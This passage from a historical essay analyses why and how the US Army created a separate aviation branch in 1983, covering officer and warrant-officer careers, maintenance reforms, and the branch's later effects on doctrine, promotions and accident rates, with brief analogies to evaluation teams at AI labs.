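The Army's leaders knew about the career problem and tried to solve it without creating a new branch. During the 1970s the Army began to give officers career "specialties", such as personnel or operations, in addition to their branches. Managers would use the specialty to give an officer repeated assignments and training in one kind of work. Aviation was not one of these specialties at first.

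Major General George Putnam, the director of military personnel policy, recommended a branch for aviation after a three-and-a-half-year study of officer careers. General Bernard Rogers, the chief of staff, rejected the recommendation. According to an account that Albertson quotes, aviation became an "entry specialty" within a "carrier" branch, and aviators were to be "experts in aviation". The Army gave pilots specialty codes, which made them easier to identify and assign.

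The specialty was a half measure. It made the demand for expertise explicit and let personnel managers identify aviators and plan some of their jobs around flying. But the officers still belonged to their carrier branches and competed there for promotion against the same peers as before. The branch schools also kept responsibility for the manuals.

Some aviators held the Army's highest posts, including Westmoreland and the men who in 1978 commanded its forces in Europe, Korea and the continental United States. They are weak evidence that flying helped a career, because until the 1970s the Army sent selected colonels and generals to flight school. A senior officer could make his reputation on the ground and learn to fly afterwards. By 1980 the Army had ended flight training for majors and above and was discouraging colonels and generals from flying unless their job required it. Pilots then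 had less reason to expect future commanders with firsthand knowledge of their work.

### What the warrant officers wanted

Warrant officers had an easier position in one respect, because the Army expected them to spend their careers flying. But commissioned officers led their units, and many warrant officers disliked the leadership they got. They told the TRADOC Review staff that these officers seemed to be "marking time" in aviation until they could return to their carrier branches and do something useful for their careers. They asked for "Real Live Officers", meaning leaders who understood both the aircraft and the tactics and intended to stay.

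The commissioned officers were hardly to blame for this, given how the Army promoted them. The career rules also hurt their subordinates, since a warrant officer might serve under several such officers in turn.

Pay was another complaint. Under the 1974 act, a warrant officer's flight pay rose to at most $200 a month, compared with $245 for a commissioned pilot. A contributor to the magazine *Army Aviation* (1980) called it "particularly distressing" that the Defense Department had dropped a plan to make the rates equal. That same month, the Army Aviation Association of America (1980) wrote to Defense Secretary Harold Brown about the difficulty of keeping skilled warrant officers.

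Part of the Army's heavy loss of warrant officers by 1983 had little to do with the lack of a branch. Congress set the rates of flight pay and could have raised them for warrant officers with or without an aviation branch. A branch chief might have argued harder for higher pay but could not have set it.

### Mechanics in the Transportation Corps

Enlisted soldiers kept the helicopters flying. The most visible were the crew chiefs, each responsible for the condition of a particular aircraft. They belonged to the Transportation Corps, and the sergeant major quoted in the U.S. Army's 2008 article called the branches in charge of aviation soldiers "often disinterested".

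The Army had signs of trouble with maintenance by the mid-1970s. An Army research laboratory at Fort Eustis commissioned Sikorsky Aircraft's *Helicopter Maintenance Effectiveness Analysis* (1975), which surveyed more than 500 Huey and Chinook mechanics with 50 questions. From their answers, the laboratory identified several aspects of maintenance that needed more study.

The larger study came four years later. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Bullard (1985) explains in *Career Management Field 67* that the Army ordered it in 1979 after realising that the quality of its aircraft maintenance was slipping. Joe Cribbins, of the logistics staff at Army headquarters, sponsored the work. His team examined all 17 enlisted job specialties in aircraft repair and produced about 76 findings and 48 recommendations, which the Army's vice chief of staff heard and accepted on September 29, 1980.

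The team gave six causes for the decline. Units were organised wrongly, job specialties did not fit the work, and posts carried the wrong ranks. Too few soldiers stayed, training was not effective enough, and equipment had become more complex. A proponent for aviation could do little about the complexity of the equipment, but most of the other problems were ones a proponent is meant to manage.

The vice chief of staff gave the problem to TRADOC, and the Transportation School, as proponent, wrote the plan. It replaced the 17 job specialties with 30. The Army would train technical inspectors for each type of aircraft, and supervisors would specialize in a family of two types instead of overseeing all of them. New mechanics, whom the old courses had prepared to assist others, would learn to do repairs themselves. A crew chief could stay with one type of aircraft through several promotions, up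 to staff sergeant.

This episode is the best evidence that the Army could repair its aviation system without an aviation branch. Headquarters found the fault, a ground branch's school designed a thorough remedy, and the vice chief approved the plan in February 1981, two years before the branch existed. Bullard belonged to the Transportation Corps, which may help explain his favorable view of its planning, but he also describes its difficulties frankly.

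Teams visited every major Army post twice between September 1982 and June 1983 to explain the plan and ask soldiers about their experience and wishes. Bullard reports that the visits impressed the soldiers, who reasoned that headquarters would not have sent people unless the matter was important. The Army meant to move soldiers into their new specialties in April 1984, but had to wait until July because the major commands had made so many mistakes in the documents listing each unit's positions. About 2,500 soldiers changed specialty, some five years after the study began.

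Bullard complained that the commands changed the entries they wanted to change, or could afford to, and not always the ones headquarters had ordered. The Transportation School had no authority over them. An aviation school would have had the same difficulty, so dispersed proponency does not explain the whole delay.

Shoemaker remembered the enlisted aviation force as high quality throughout the decade, despite changing job titles and shortages of people. This may be consistent with the 1980 findings, because good mechanics in badly designed jobs can keep aircraft flying until enough of them leave.

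### Was this neglect?

The Army spent heavily on aircraft in this period, so Tate's conclusion that Army aviation seemed to be suffering from "extreme neglect" by 1982 is too sweeping. Two of the "big five", the Army's highest-priority equipment programmes of the 1970s, produced the UH-60 Black Hawk, a helicopter that could carry a whole infantry squad, and the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter. The Army also improved its Chinooks and Cobras and adapted ground soldiers' night-vision goggles for use in the air.

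In October 1975 about 50 senior officers, including the chief of staff and the heads of the branch schools, met for two days at Fort Hood, Texas, to discuss the tactics and training of aviation units. They watched helicopters fire live ammunition by day and night. Shoemaker says the meeting renewed their commitment to a strong aviation force with modern equipment.

The Army had good reason to invest. In trials at Ansbach in West Germany, which Tate dates to 1973, teams of scout and attack helicopters fought mock battles. They "killed" an average of 18 of the enemy for each loss of their own, and more than 30 in some scenarios where the enemy was breaking through. Tate takes these figures from the Mission Area Analysis, which aviation's own advocates wrote. Mock battles also leave out much of the fear and confusion of real ones. Still, even a third of that ratio would have been a strong argument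 for attack helicopters.

The Ansbach results also depended on how the crews flew. Shoemaker lists these trials among the experiments showing that flying low was still the pilot's main way to survive and win, despite new paints, radar warnings and shielding for hot exhausts. A 1975 exercise in Germany led to the related conclusion that helicopters were most effective when they shared the ground forces' plans and control measures. Both findings concerned tactics and training, the weakest parts of Army aviation, and a better helicopter would not provide either.

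In some ways the new equipment made the other problems worse. Each helicopter cost more, and mechanics had more to learn because it needed more elaborate tools and test equipment. Pilots had more to learn too, and the staff at Fort Rucker expected these demands to grow faster in the 1980s. They had chosen to meet larger Soviet forces with better machines, which required people who knew how to use and repair them.

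The neglect was therefore selective. Of the signs suggested earlier, the shortage of senior posts, the obstacles to promotion and the state of the manuals all point to neglect, but the money for equipment points against it. The same distinction matters for AI labs, because a lab could have a large budget for running tests while offering poor careers to the people who design them.

The general state of the Army in the 1970s explains some of aviation's problems. The Army was short of money and people, had lost many experienced sergeants in Vietnam and had to recruit without a draft. General Edward Meyer, a later chief of staff, called it a "hollow army". In September 1982 the Aviation Center argued that the other combat branches had escaped aviation's particular problems because each had its own school and chief. That is plausible for the scattered manuals and double careers, which resulted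 directly from how aviation was organised, but less convincing for training and the loss of skilled people, which were problems throughout the Army.

The Army may also have treated aircraft and people differently partly because of who was in charge. In April 1973 it appointed Brigadier General Samuel Cockerham as the first manager of the programme that produced the Apache, which made one officer responsible for getting that helicopter built. Nobody had the same responsibility for the tactics its crews would use. The commander at Fort Rucker came closest, but he could only give advice.

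## The decision to create an aviation branch, 1978 to 1983

Army pilots had talked about a branch of their own since the early 1950s. General James Merryman, who later commanded the Aviation Center, heard the idea when he arrived in Europe for his first assignment after flight school. In an email that Tate cites, he recalled that nobody "who mattered" took it seriously at the time.

Brigadier General W.E. Sweet made another long study of whether aviation should have its own branch, and in January 1979, with support from Major General Putnam, he recommended one. General Bernard Rogers, the chief of staff, asked all the Army's four-star generals for their views in 1978 and 1979. Tate says Rogers did this in private messages, while Major General Benjamin Harrison, whom Albertson quotes, remembered a meeting. Both report that no general supported the idea. Two, including General John Vessey,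 thought the Army might need a branch one day, and the rest strongly opposed it.

Vessey and Shoemaker were among the aviators then in high command, so this was not a case of ground officers overruling pilots. Some of the people who knew most about Army flying thought a branch would harm it.

### General Galvin's proposal

In the Mission Area Analysis of January 1982, the Aviation Center's staff reopened the question and recommended a branch, mainly because they thought commissioned pilots were badly trained to lead aviation units. They wanted separate basic and advanced courses for aviation officers. They also argued that training the same officer fully in two trades was now harder to justify, because fuel and ammunition had become much more expensive during the 1970s while the Army's budget shrank. Tate considers this one of the most persuasive arguments for a branch.

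The analysis went to the Systems Program Review in March 1982. Panels of generals had each studied part of it, and they reported to Vessey, by then the vice chief of staff, and to General Glenn Otis, who now headed TRADOC. The heads of the commands responsible for combat units and for equipment also attended, with about 50 other generals from across the Army.

On March 25, Major General John Galvin, an infantry division commander who was not a pilot, presented his panel's report. He told the meeting that aviation's doctrine and the training based on it were in such disarray that the only sensible solution was a branch with a proper school. According to Colonel Ernest Estes, whom Albertson quotes, Galvin said aviation needed a "heart" like those of the other combat arms, meaning a home where its own experts taught its officers. The proposal dismayed some of the generals. Galvin's superior,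 Lieutenant General Jack Mackmull, had strongly suggested to him that the branch was the key issue, so the proposal was not entirely Galvin's own.

Tate writes that Galvin led the panel on doctrine, but Estes and Harrison both remembered his "Training Panel" report. Estes and Harrison are probably right, because both served on the group that studied Galvin's proposal that summer, and the recommendations Estes describes were mostly about courses. The difference matters little, since Galvin blamed the poor training on the poor doctrine.

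The generals at the review agreed that aviation's worst problems needed action, but not on what to do. Vessey compared the proposal to a horse that "just dropped a bunch of apples in the road". He said the Army could sweep them aside and go on, or use them as fertilizer. He asked Otis what he planned to do, and Otis agreed to take on the question.

### The studies of 1982

Otis told Major General Carl McNair, the commander of the Aviation Center, to have a study done within 90 days. In June, Otis approved the terms of the study, called the TRADOC Review. They covered the balance between commissioned and warrant officers, the division of work within TRADOC, proponency, and a separate branch.

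Harrison was an infantryman and pilot who had commanded ground and air units. The other members were Estes, a retired artillery officer and pilot; John Valaer, a warrant officer pilot; and Richard West, a retired lieutenant general. West was an engineer and former comptroller of the Army, and he was not a pilot. Over the summer the group held 28 meetings and visited 11 corps and divisions, five TRADOC centers and three equipment organisations. It consulted people ranging in rank from sergeant to lieutenant general and read 21 earlier studies, the Mission Area Analysis and the results of the Systems Program Review.

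The group found a strong desire for change, but not all the answers supported creating a branch. The prevailing view was that aircraft had become too sophisticated for part-time aviators, but that aviators also needed more experience of the other combat arms. A branch would give officers more time with aircraft and less with ground troops. The group still recommended one, arguing that nobody could master both modern aircraft and modern ground weapons, that officers needed a predictable career, and that putting the experts together at Fort Rucker would clarify responsibilities.

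In August, Otis briefed a board of generals at Fort Gordon, Georgia, for more than three hours. Most agreed to send the study to the chief of staff for a decision, though this did not commit them to supporting a branch.

The staff at Fort Rucker published their Aviation Development Plan in September, the same month the review group finished its report. McNair explained that the plan turned the Mission Area Analysis's general remedies into projects with dates, so that the Army could budget for them. The Aviation Development Plan also made the case for a branch. It blamed aviation's troubles on three connected weaknesses: officers were poorly trained in tactics and management, proponency was divided among the schools, and aviation specialists were scattered across the branches.

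These studies were not independent of each other. The Aviation Center wrote the Mission Area Analysis and the Development Plan, and its commander was ordered to arrange the TRADOC Review, whose members read the center's work. Three of the four members Albertson lists were pilots. The center stood to gain the other schools' work. McNair became the first chief of the branch, according to the Vertical Flight Society's *Carl Herbert McNair, Jr*. Forty years later, a successor at Fort Rucker credited him with having "pushed the branch across the finish line" (Morris, 2023, *USAACE names headquarters building to honor Aviation branch founder*).

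McNair had apparently changed his mind, though. In September 1975, as an infantry colonel at Fort Rucker, he contributed an article titled "No, Says Another Veteran!" to the debate in the magazine *Army Aviation*. Support from people with nothing to gain is the best evidence that the case for a branch did not rest on the center's interests. Galvin was an infantry commander, and Otis could have left the schools as they were.

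### The four objections

Otis presented the review group's recommendations at the Army commanders' conference in October 1982. Harrison recalled that Otis had not changed a word of them. General Frederick Kroesen, who commanded the Army in Europe, and General Richard Cavazos, the head of Forces Command, led strong opposition. Shoemaker and Hamilton Howze, both retired generals and pilots, were the most outspoken opponents. Howze had led the 1962 board.

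The generals who opposed a separate aviation branch objected mainly that pilots had to be soldiers first. They accepted that an officer would struggle to stay proficient both in the air and on the ground, but they thought he had to try. They worried that a pilot who had never served with ground troops might become a "flyboy" and respond less readily to the commander on the ground. These generals had served in Vietnam and did not want to lose the quick support that helicopters had given there.

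Supporters replied that the Army no longer had the time or money to train an officer fully for both jobs, and that pilots would have to learn about ground fighting in exercises with ground units. They also pointed out that artillery and engineer officers belonged to their own branches and still responded to field commanders.

The artillery was a good example, but the reply left a problem that Shoemaker later described. Some generals and senior aviators argued that aircraft had become so complex that officers had to concentrate on them full time. Warrant officers already did that. Commissioned officers were supposed to know how to fit aviation into a ground battle, and nobody had explained how they would learn it. Joint exercises might teach them, if the Army held enough and ground commanders took part. The opponents also had a problem, because under the 1979 career pattern most new pilots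 had not served in a ground unit either.

Major General Robert Wetzel, the head of the Infantry School, at first opposed a branch because he wanted some infantry officers to keep flying. He changed his mind when he considered the career such an officer would have. To be fully qualified, he thought, the officer would need to command a rifle company as a captain and an infantry battalion as a lieutenant colonel. There were enough companies for this, but there would not be enough battalions, so Wetzel concluded that a branch was probably the best solution.

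Opponents also argued that infantry, armor, intelligence and signal units used aircraft in different ways, and that a single school at Fort Rucker might not serve them all well. Supporters agreed that the needs differed, but said the same was true of any branch that supported several others. Engineers built bridges for tanks and cleared mines for infantry without belonging to either branch. Their example showed that one branch could serve several users, although it did not guarantee that aviation would do so well. If two branches wanted the same improvement to different helicopters, Fort Rucker would decide which to recommend first, and the other branch would no longer have its own aviation proponent to argue its case.

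Some opponents feared that a separate aviation branch would be easier for the Air Force to take over as a single unit. Supporters thought the Air Force would not want it. Army helicopters operated near the front from improvised sites and had only tactical missions, while the Air Force preferred protected bases in the rear and also had strategic missions. Army helicopters also relieved the Air Force of some pressure to support ground troops, a job it had never much liked.

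Others still had the older fear of what Cribbins, in *The Modern Era Arrives, 1983-1992*, calls "another Army Air Corps". The Air Force's lack of interest in helicopters did not address this fear, because a branch could stay in the Army and still lose interest in the infantry. According to the Army Aviation Museum's *Coming of Age*, opposition weakened because aviators had shown their commitment to ground troops in Vietnam. But those pilots had belonged to the ground branches, so their record could not show how officers would behave without that tie, and the aviation branch's first eighteen years gave better evidence.

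The last objection was that there were too few aviation commands, and officers needed a command to be promoted. If pilots could no longer compete for infantry or armor commands, many would have nothing to command. This gave ambitious captains a serious reason to prefer the old system, even if it treated them badly.

### How Army 86 created more commands

The Army largely removed this last problem while redesigning its heavy divisions, which fought with tanks and armored infantry vehicles. Starry's planners at TRADOC began the redesign in September 1978 to suit the weapons due to arrive by 1986. *A History of Army 86* (Romjue, 1982) is TRADOC's official account of the work. To a heavy division's three ground brigades, the planners added a fourth brigade, the air cavalry attack brigade, which would bring all the division's aircraft under one commander.

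The design caused arguments within the Army. At a conference in July 1979, the Armor School and TRADOC headquarters presented competing versions of the aviation brigade. Starry chose the smaller TRADOC version for one level of the division's design and the Armor School's for a larger one. General Edward Meyer, who had succeeded Rogers as chief of staff that June, approved the new division in principle on October 18, but he and the Army's commanders hesitated over the aviation part. Army headquarters told TRADOC to reconsider how many helicopters should belong to divisions and how many to corps, the formations above them. The planners changed the aviation brigade significantly before Meyer gave final approval to the division on August 1, 1980.

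The version of the brigade that Tate describes had 1,336 soldiers and 134 helicopters, including 48 attack and 44 scout helicopters. It had two air cavalry squadrons, a support battalion and a maintenance battalion. A colonel would command the brigade, and a lieutenant colonel would command each of its four units. Previously, a division had offered aviators one battalion to command.

In July 1979 the planners had compared the existing force with 12 of the new divisions. Twelve aviation brigades would replace 12 aviation battalions and various smaller units. If each brigade matched the one Tate describes, those divisions alone would have 12 commands for colonels and 48 for lieutenant colonels. The count is rough, because the design kept changing and the Army had not yet formed most of the brigades when it approved the branch. Still, officers could now expect enough commands for a career in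 aviation.

McNair later called the new brigades a "major driver" of the branch. They are also better evidence than the Aviation Center's studies that the Army needed to organise aviation differently, because their designers were not trying to create a branch. The Armor School proposed the brigade, but the school's commandant opposed the branch throughout. Starry, who oversaw the design, also opposed a branch.

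The brigades made a branch practical but not necessary, because the Army could have given the new commands to pilots from the infantry, armor and artillery. Major General Louis Wagner, the Armor School's commandant, argued that armor officers who flew already often commanded reconnaissance squadrons and battalions. More aviation units would have given them more such chances. Enough new commands would have eased the shortage of posts with or without a branch, but they would not have given Fort Rucker authority over the manuals or freed pilots from competing with officers who had spent their careers on the ground.

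### Who approved the branch

Meyer also consulted his four-star generals before deciding. Tate reports that none was strongly in favour and that two, Starry and Kroesen, were strongly opposed. He places Starry at TRADOC, but Starry left that command in July 1981, so either the meeting took place earlier than Tate's account implies or, more likely, Starry had already moved to another post. The Army Aviation Museum's description of a "near consensus" by 1983 therefore seems to overstate the agreement. Most leaders agreed that aviation had serious problems, and some had come to accept a branch as the solution, but several of the most senior had not.

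Meyer had served in Vietnam as a deputy brigade commander in the airmobile 1st Cavalry Division, and then as the division's chief of staff. On March 9, 1983, he sent Secretary of the Army John Marsh a memorandum recommending that aviation become a basic branch. Marsh approved the recommendation on April 12.

Several accounts, including Albertson's and Cribbins's, say Meyer approved the branch. The sequence of documents explains the confusion. Meyer made the decision within the uniformed Army, but only the Secretary could create a branch, so Marsh's approval was decisive. *Army Aviation Anniversary Monday, plays key role in National Defense* (Lara, 2021) describes the two steps in that order. The Vertical Flight Society dates Marsh's approval to April 13, but the order that created the branch gives April 12.

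The Army issued that order, General Orders No. 6, ten months later, on February 15, 1984, with effect from April 12, 1983. General John Wickham, Meyer's successor as chief of staff, signed it "By Order of the Secretary of the Army". The U.S. Army's *The Army Aviation Branch celebrates its 40th birthday* (2023) dates his signature to April 12, 1983, when Meyer was still chief of staff. Tate also writes that Marsh approved the order that day, although Marsh approved Meyer's recommendation, not the order. The Army had already begun to set up the branch on June 6, 1983, the anniversary of the 1942 order that gave the artillery its planes.

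### Why it took so long

Marsh approved the branch less than thirteen months after Galvin proposed it, which was quick for a decision that took work away from several powerful schools. The longer delay came before 1982, and there were good reasons for part of it.

One argument for a branch was that aircraft had become more complex. In 1942 an artillery officer could learn to fly a Cub and go back to his guns without forgetting much. The Black Hawk, which the Army chose in December 1976, and the Apache, which it approved for full production in March 1982, demanded far more of a pilot. Rudolph Ostovich, the former doubter, told Morris that officers could no longer "check in and out every year or so" and remain professionals. Albertson goes further and argues, with the benefit of hindsight, that growing complexity made a branch inevitable. But complexity had grown steadily since the 1950s, so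 it does not explain why the Army acted in 1983 rather than 1973. The Army could also have responded by leaving the flying to warrant officers.

The Army's ideas about fighting had also changed. Its 1976 manual kept attack helicopters under ground commanders, so it was reasonable for a ground school to write their tactics. In August 1982 the Army published a new manual based on AirLand Battle, a doctrine of striking the enemy's reserves far behind the front as well as its attacking troops. The doctrine still relied mainly on Air Force planes and artillery for the distant strikes, but planners hoped the Apache would join them. Neither the infantry school nor the armor school had much experience teaching how a helicopter brigade could fight on its own, possibly with ground units under its command. The prospect of such operations strengthened the case for a branch, but it also gave opponents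 more reason to fear that pilots would drift away from the troops they supported.

Creating enough commands also took time. When Rogers asked his generals in 1979, the new division existed only as competing designs. Aviators who joined a separate branch that year would have had good reason to worry about promotion.

Resistance from the schools played some part in the delay. Tate says they were reluctant to give up their authority over aviation, and Wagner's opposition fits that explanation. But his argument about armor officers' commands was also reasonable, so his motives are hard to judge. Wetzel stood to lose authority too, yet he came to support a branch. The schools' resistance does not explain the unanimous refusal of 1979, because the four-star generals had the rank to overrule them. Howze and Shoemaker also had no posts to protect when they spoke against a branch in 1982. Their concern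 about losing touch with the infantry seems to have been sincere, and it probably delayed the branch more than the schools' self-interest did.

But most of these reasons concern officers' careers and do not explain why the Army waited to give one school responsibility for aviation's manuals. In his instructions to the review group, Otis treated proponency and a separate branch as different questions, and the Army could have settled them separately. When Starry wrote to the Aviation Center in August 1978, he could have put its commander in charge of all aviation doctrine instead of making him an adviser on it. The Army could have made this change without the Apache or any new commands, and pilots could have stayed in their carrier branches. The Infantry and Armor Schools would have objected, but they reported to Starry.

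## What the aviation branch changed after 1983

The branch began with very little under its control. The Aviation Center at Fort Rucker took over the rest of Army aviation piece by piece over about five years. According to Tate, Major General Bobby Maddox, an early commander of the center under the branch (not the William Maddox who had defended the old system), put new courses for aviation officers first. The basic course for lieutenants and the advanced course for captains opened in 1984. According to the Army Aviation Museum, the Army's air traffic control organisation joined the branch in 1986, Fort Rucker opened an academy for sergeants in 1987, and the branch absorbed the Aviation Logistics School, which had depended on the Transportation Center at Fort Eustis, in 1988.

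Cribbins, who had sponsored the 1979 study of mechanics, called the integration of logistics a major feature of the new branch, but it was one of the last changes to be made. By then the Aviation Center wrote the standards and trained the people. Its commander could also speak for aviation as the head of a branch, though the central boards still decided promotions.

### One school for the manuals

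Major General Ellis Parker, a later commander at Fort Rucker, overhauled the manuals. By 2001 the center was responsible for 19 titles on Tate's list. Five covered subjects that several schools had once divided among themselves: aviation operations as a whole, aviation brigades, attack helicopters, utility and cargo helicopters, and air cavalry. An officer planning an air assault no longer had to reconcile guidance from three schools. The Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, directed a review to keep the Army's doctrine consistent, and the other branches could still comment through it.

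The Aviation Center had produced only two doctrinal manuals in 1982, but the increase to 19 is smaller than it looks because the later list includes technical handbooks on subjects such as weather and the recovery of damaged aircraft. Tate marks only two of the 19 as current. Fort Rucker was revising or writing 13, and the other four needed revision, including the 1997 manual on attack helicopters. The weather handbook dated from September 1982, before the branch existed. Having a single owner made it clear who was responsible for replacing old manuals, but that owner still had to find the time and the writers.

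The center also wrote a training manual for the crews of each type of aircraft, and programmes for training and testing whole units. Aviation units across the Army based their training on these programmes. This was a clear improvement on the divided training of the 1970s.

### Ten slow years at the promotion boards

Aviators' careers took longer to improve. Tate reports that aviators did worse at promotion boards than officers of other branches for about ten years, though he gives no rates. In 1991 Benjamin Harrison, the retired general who had led the TRADOC Review, complained in *Army* magazine that a new list of colonels chosen for promotion to brigadier general included only one aviator. An earlier list of new major generals also had only one. An anonymous reader wrote in to protest the promotion rates, and some aviators wondered whether creating the branch had been a mistake.

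Some lag was probably unavoidable, because the colonels whom the boards considered in 1991 had spent their early careers in the old system.

By 2001 aviators' careers were going as well as those of other officers or better. The Army had also chosen Major General Richard Cody to command the 101st Air Assault Division, making him the first aviation branch officer to lead a division. Tate calls careers an area of "absolute success" for the branch, but he credits mainly the commands that the Army 86 brigades supplied. The branch added a career path that let an officer fly for years without falling behind in another specialty.

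### Losing touch with the ground

Tate was an aviation officer who had commanded an air cavalry troop. He concluded that both sides of the 1982 debate had been right, because the branch had fixed or improved most of what its supporters had complained about, and its pilots had drifted away from ground combat, as its opponents had feared.

He traces the drift to the Army's 1986 operations manual, which listed aviation as a manoeuvre arm. This put aviation beside infantry and armor as a force that could itself move against the enemy as well as support other troops. The young branch wanted more responsibility and had good reason to welcome the label. Its attack units concentrated on "deep" attacks far behind enemy lines, which they could carry out largely on their own, and paid less attention to the "close" fight, in which helicopters work beside ground troops.

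Deep attack had an impressive start. Early on January 17, 1991, nine Apaches, a Black Hawk and four Air Force helicopters opened a gap in Iraq's air defences for the first bombers of the Gulf War. Fourteen Apache battalions served in the war, and some destroyed large numbers of tanks. But every aviation battalion commander in the war had begun his career in a ground branch, so the victory is as much evidence of the quality of the officers the old system had produced as of the new branch's training. Tate thought the real test would come when the commanders had been aviators for their whole careers.

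By the late 1990s, some ground officers were unimpressed with Army aviators. At the National Training Center in California, visiting brigades fight mock battles against a resident force that plays the enemy. In October 1999 the commander of that force said that Apache and Kiowa Warrior crews "have not influenced the outcome of any force-on-force battle" in his 16 months there. Another senior commander said that aviators needed to be more comfortable talking to ground units' operations officers than to air traffic controllers. At a symposium in 2000, Lieutenant General Johnny Riggs said the branch was "in a crisis" because officers in the other combat arms thought little of aviators' grasp of combined operations.

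These are opinions, and Tate took several of them from Harrison's magazine articles. But Harrison had recommended the branch, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. He blamed a lack of shared training and wanted aviation brigades to practise commanding ground battalions. The budget was another cause. The Army had begun leaving attack helicopters out of some exercises at the National Training Center to save money, so pilots and ground commanders lost practice with each other. Crews trained for deep attack also had trouble finding distant targets there because they received little intelligence about them, a problem that years of ground experience would not have solved.

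Kosovo is weaker evidence. In 1999 the Army sent a force built around Apaches to Albania to attack Serbian armor. The deployment took much longer than expected, two Apaches crashed in rehearsals, and the force never fought. Tate calls this the branch's one "black eye". The deployment raises doubts about how quickly an attack force could deploy and how ready its crews were, but not about whether the pilots understood infantry.

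The manuals provide more direct evidence of drift. Tate looked through every title on Fort Rucker's list and found no mention of close air support as a mission for Army aviation. Yet the Army had developed attack helicopters because it needed such support, and its pilots had provided it quickly in Vietnam. The only manual he found that treated helicopters as a means of close air support was a dictionary of military terms that the Army shared with the Marines. Marine helicopters routinely flew such missions, so the aircraft were not the obstacle.

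Still, the Army could leave out the term "close air support" without abandoning the work. The Air Force had claimed that mission since the 1940s, and the Army had reasons to avoid the phrase that were unrelated to pilots' attitudes. The missing term and the complaints from the training center are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

### The ground duty that new pilots never did

The TRADOC Review had foreseen this problem in 1982 and proposed a safeguard. Every officer accepted for flight training would join the aviation branch, then spend 12 to 24 months with the infantry or armor before learning to fly. After flight school he would take a six- to eight-week course in aviation tactics that emphasized working with other arms. He would then fly for three years before attending the advanced course, where some of his instructors would come from other branches.

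The generals liked the idea. According to Tate, it consoled those who opposed a branch, because pilots would still begin as soldiers on the ground. But the Army dropped it from the final plan for setting up the branch because resources were limited. Tate does not list the resources it would have required. Presumably the Army would have paid each lieutenant for one or two years before he started flight school, when it was already short of pilots, and the ground branches would have had to find posts for him.

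The Army did not replace this safeguard. It only urged aviation commanders to watch for "aviation centric thinking" in young officers, but that became harder once the commanders had spent their own careers in aviation. The opponents therefore ended up without the safeguard that was part of the branch they had accepted, or at least tolerated.

The plan might not have worked. A year or two as a lieutenant might teach an officer how a platoon fights, but he could forget it by the time he commanded an aviation battalion some fifteen years later, unless he kept training with ground units. Harrison's shared exercises would have reached pilots throughout their careers, and ground commanders too.

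Tate suggested several ways to recover what the Army had lost. One was to let officers from the other combat arms transfer into aviation again. The Army had stopped approving these transfers in 1995 because aviators already in the branch were waiting for training on modern aircraft. Another was to post aviation liaison officers to ground battalions, as the artillery did. His most drastic idea was to copy the Special Forces, whose officers first served in another branch. Aviation units would then have had no lieutenants, and warrant officers would have led the platoons.

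An AI lab that moves its evaluators into a central office might need a similar safeguard, because evaluators who never work with a capability team could lose track of how its models are trained and used. A temporary assignment to a capability team would be the closest equivalent to the year with the infantry, but it would be easy to cut when the lab was short of evaluators.

### Did the branch make flying safer?

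Tate also gives the branch some credit for fewer accidents. He admits that newer aircraft and better night-vision equipment helped, but considers the link between the branch and the improvement too close to ignore. His own table casts doubt on that link.

The Defense Department sorts aircraft accidents by severity. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Aviation Safety* gives the rules as of 2003. An accident was class A if it killed or totally disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft, or caused at least $1 million in damage. Class B required at least $200,000 in damage or a permanent partial disability. Class C required at least $20,000 in damage or an injury that kept someone off work beyond the day it happened. Analysts divide the number of accidents by the hours flown so that a year doesn't look more dangerous just because there was more flying.

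In fiscal 1983, which ended that September, Army aircraft flew 1,589,680 hours and had 381 accidents in classes A to C, or 23.97 per 100,000 flight hours. The next year's rate was 8.19.

| | Fiscal 1983: accidents (rate) | Fiscal 1984: accidents (rate) | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 40 (2.52) | 39 (2.53) | −1 |
| Class B | 22 (1.38) | 7 (0.45) | −15 |
| Class C | 319 (20.07) | 80 (5.20) | −239 |
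| Classes A to C | 381 (23.97) | 126 (8.19) | −255 |

The branch had barely opened its first courses when accidents fell by two-thirds in a year. The fall was less remarkable than it looks because 239 of the 255 fewer accidents were in class C, the mildest of the three classes. Class A accidents fell by one, and because the Army also flew less, the class A rate rose very slightly.

The combined rate also did not keep falling, and at 8.57 in 2000 it was a little higher than in 1984. Tate writes that the rates for all classes had decreased by "at least three hundred percent". No rate can fall by more than 100 percent, so he presumably means the old rates were three or four times the new ones. For the combined rate, that comparison depends entirely on the change between fiscal 1983 and fiscal 1984.

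One possible explanation is that the Army changed its definition of class C at the start of fiscal 1984, on October 1, 1983. If it raised the minimum damage, many accidents that used to be class C would have moved into the milder classes, which the table leaves out. This would fit the totals in Aviation Week's *Worst Years for Army Accidents*, which counts 4,863 Army aviation accidents of all kinds in 1983 and 4,748 in 1984, a fall of only about 2 percent. There seem to have been nearly as many accidents as before, but far fewer in class C or above.

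*Peacetime Replacement and Crash Damage Factors for Army Aircraft* (Benson, 1989) gives the Army's accident count for fiscal 1988. Of 4,774 accidents, 32 were class A, 14 class B, 40 class C, 485 class D and 4,203 class E. With hundreds of accidents just below class C, a modest change in the dollar limit for that class could reclassify many of them.

The Pentagon has changed such limits more than once. The Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) records that the minimum damage for a class A accident rose from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989, and orders a further rise to $2 million. It also requires the services to recalculate their 2002 accident rates under the new limits, to keep the change from distorting the trend. Benson's lower limits come from a regulation of April 1987. Neither document shows whether the limits changed in October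 1983, so a change of definition is likely but unproven.

An earlier shift of the same sort may have happened between fiscal 1978 and 1980, when class B accidents fell from 77 to 15 while class C accidents rose from 166 to 281. A real change in safety is unlikely to have moved the two counts so far in opposite directions.

Class A is a better guide, because a death or a destroyed aircraft counts whatever the dollar limit. Grouping Tate's yearly figures into five-year periods smooths out good and bad years:

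| Fiscal years | Class A accidents per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | 3.21 |
| 1979–1983 | 2.77 |
| 1984–1988 | 2.26 |
| 1989–1993 | 2.11 |
| 1994–1998 | 1.17 |

The accident rate fell by about 14 percent between the two periods before the branch and by about 19 percent in the branch's first five years, but chance could easily explain the difference. The largest fall, 45 percent, came in the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the branch began. The Gulf War accounts for part of that fall, since the rate doubled to 3.69 in 1991 and raised the average for 1989 to 1993. The counts seem reliable, at least for the 1990s, because testimony by the U.S. Army (2004) gives the same numbers of class A accidents for 1993 and 1994.

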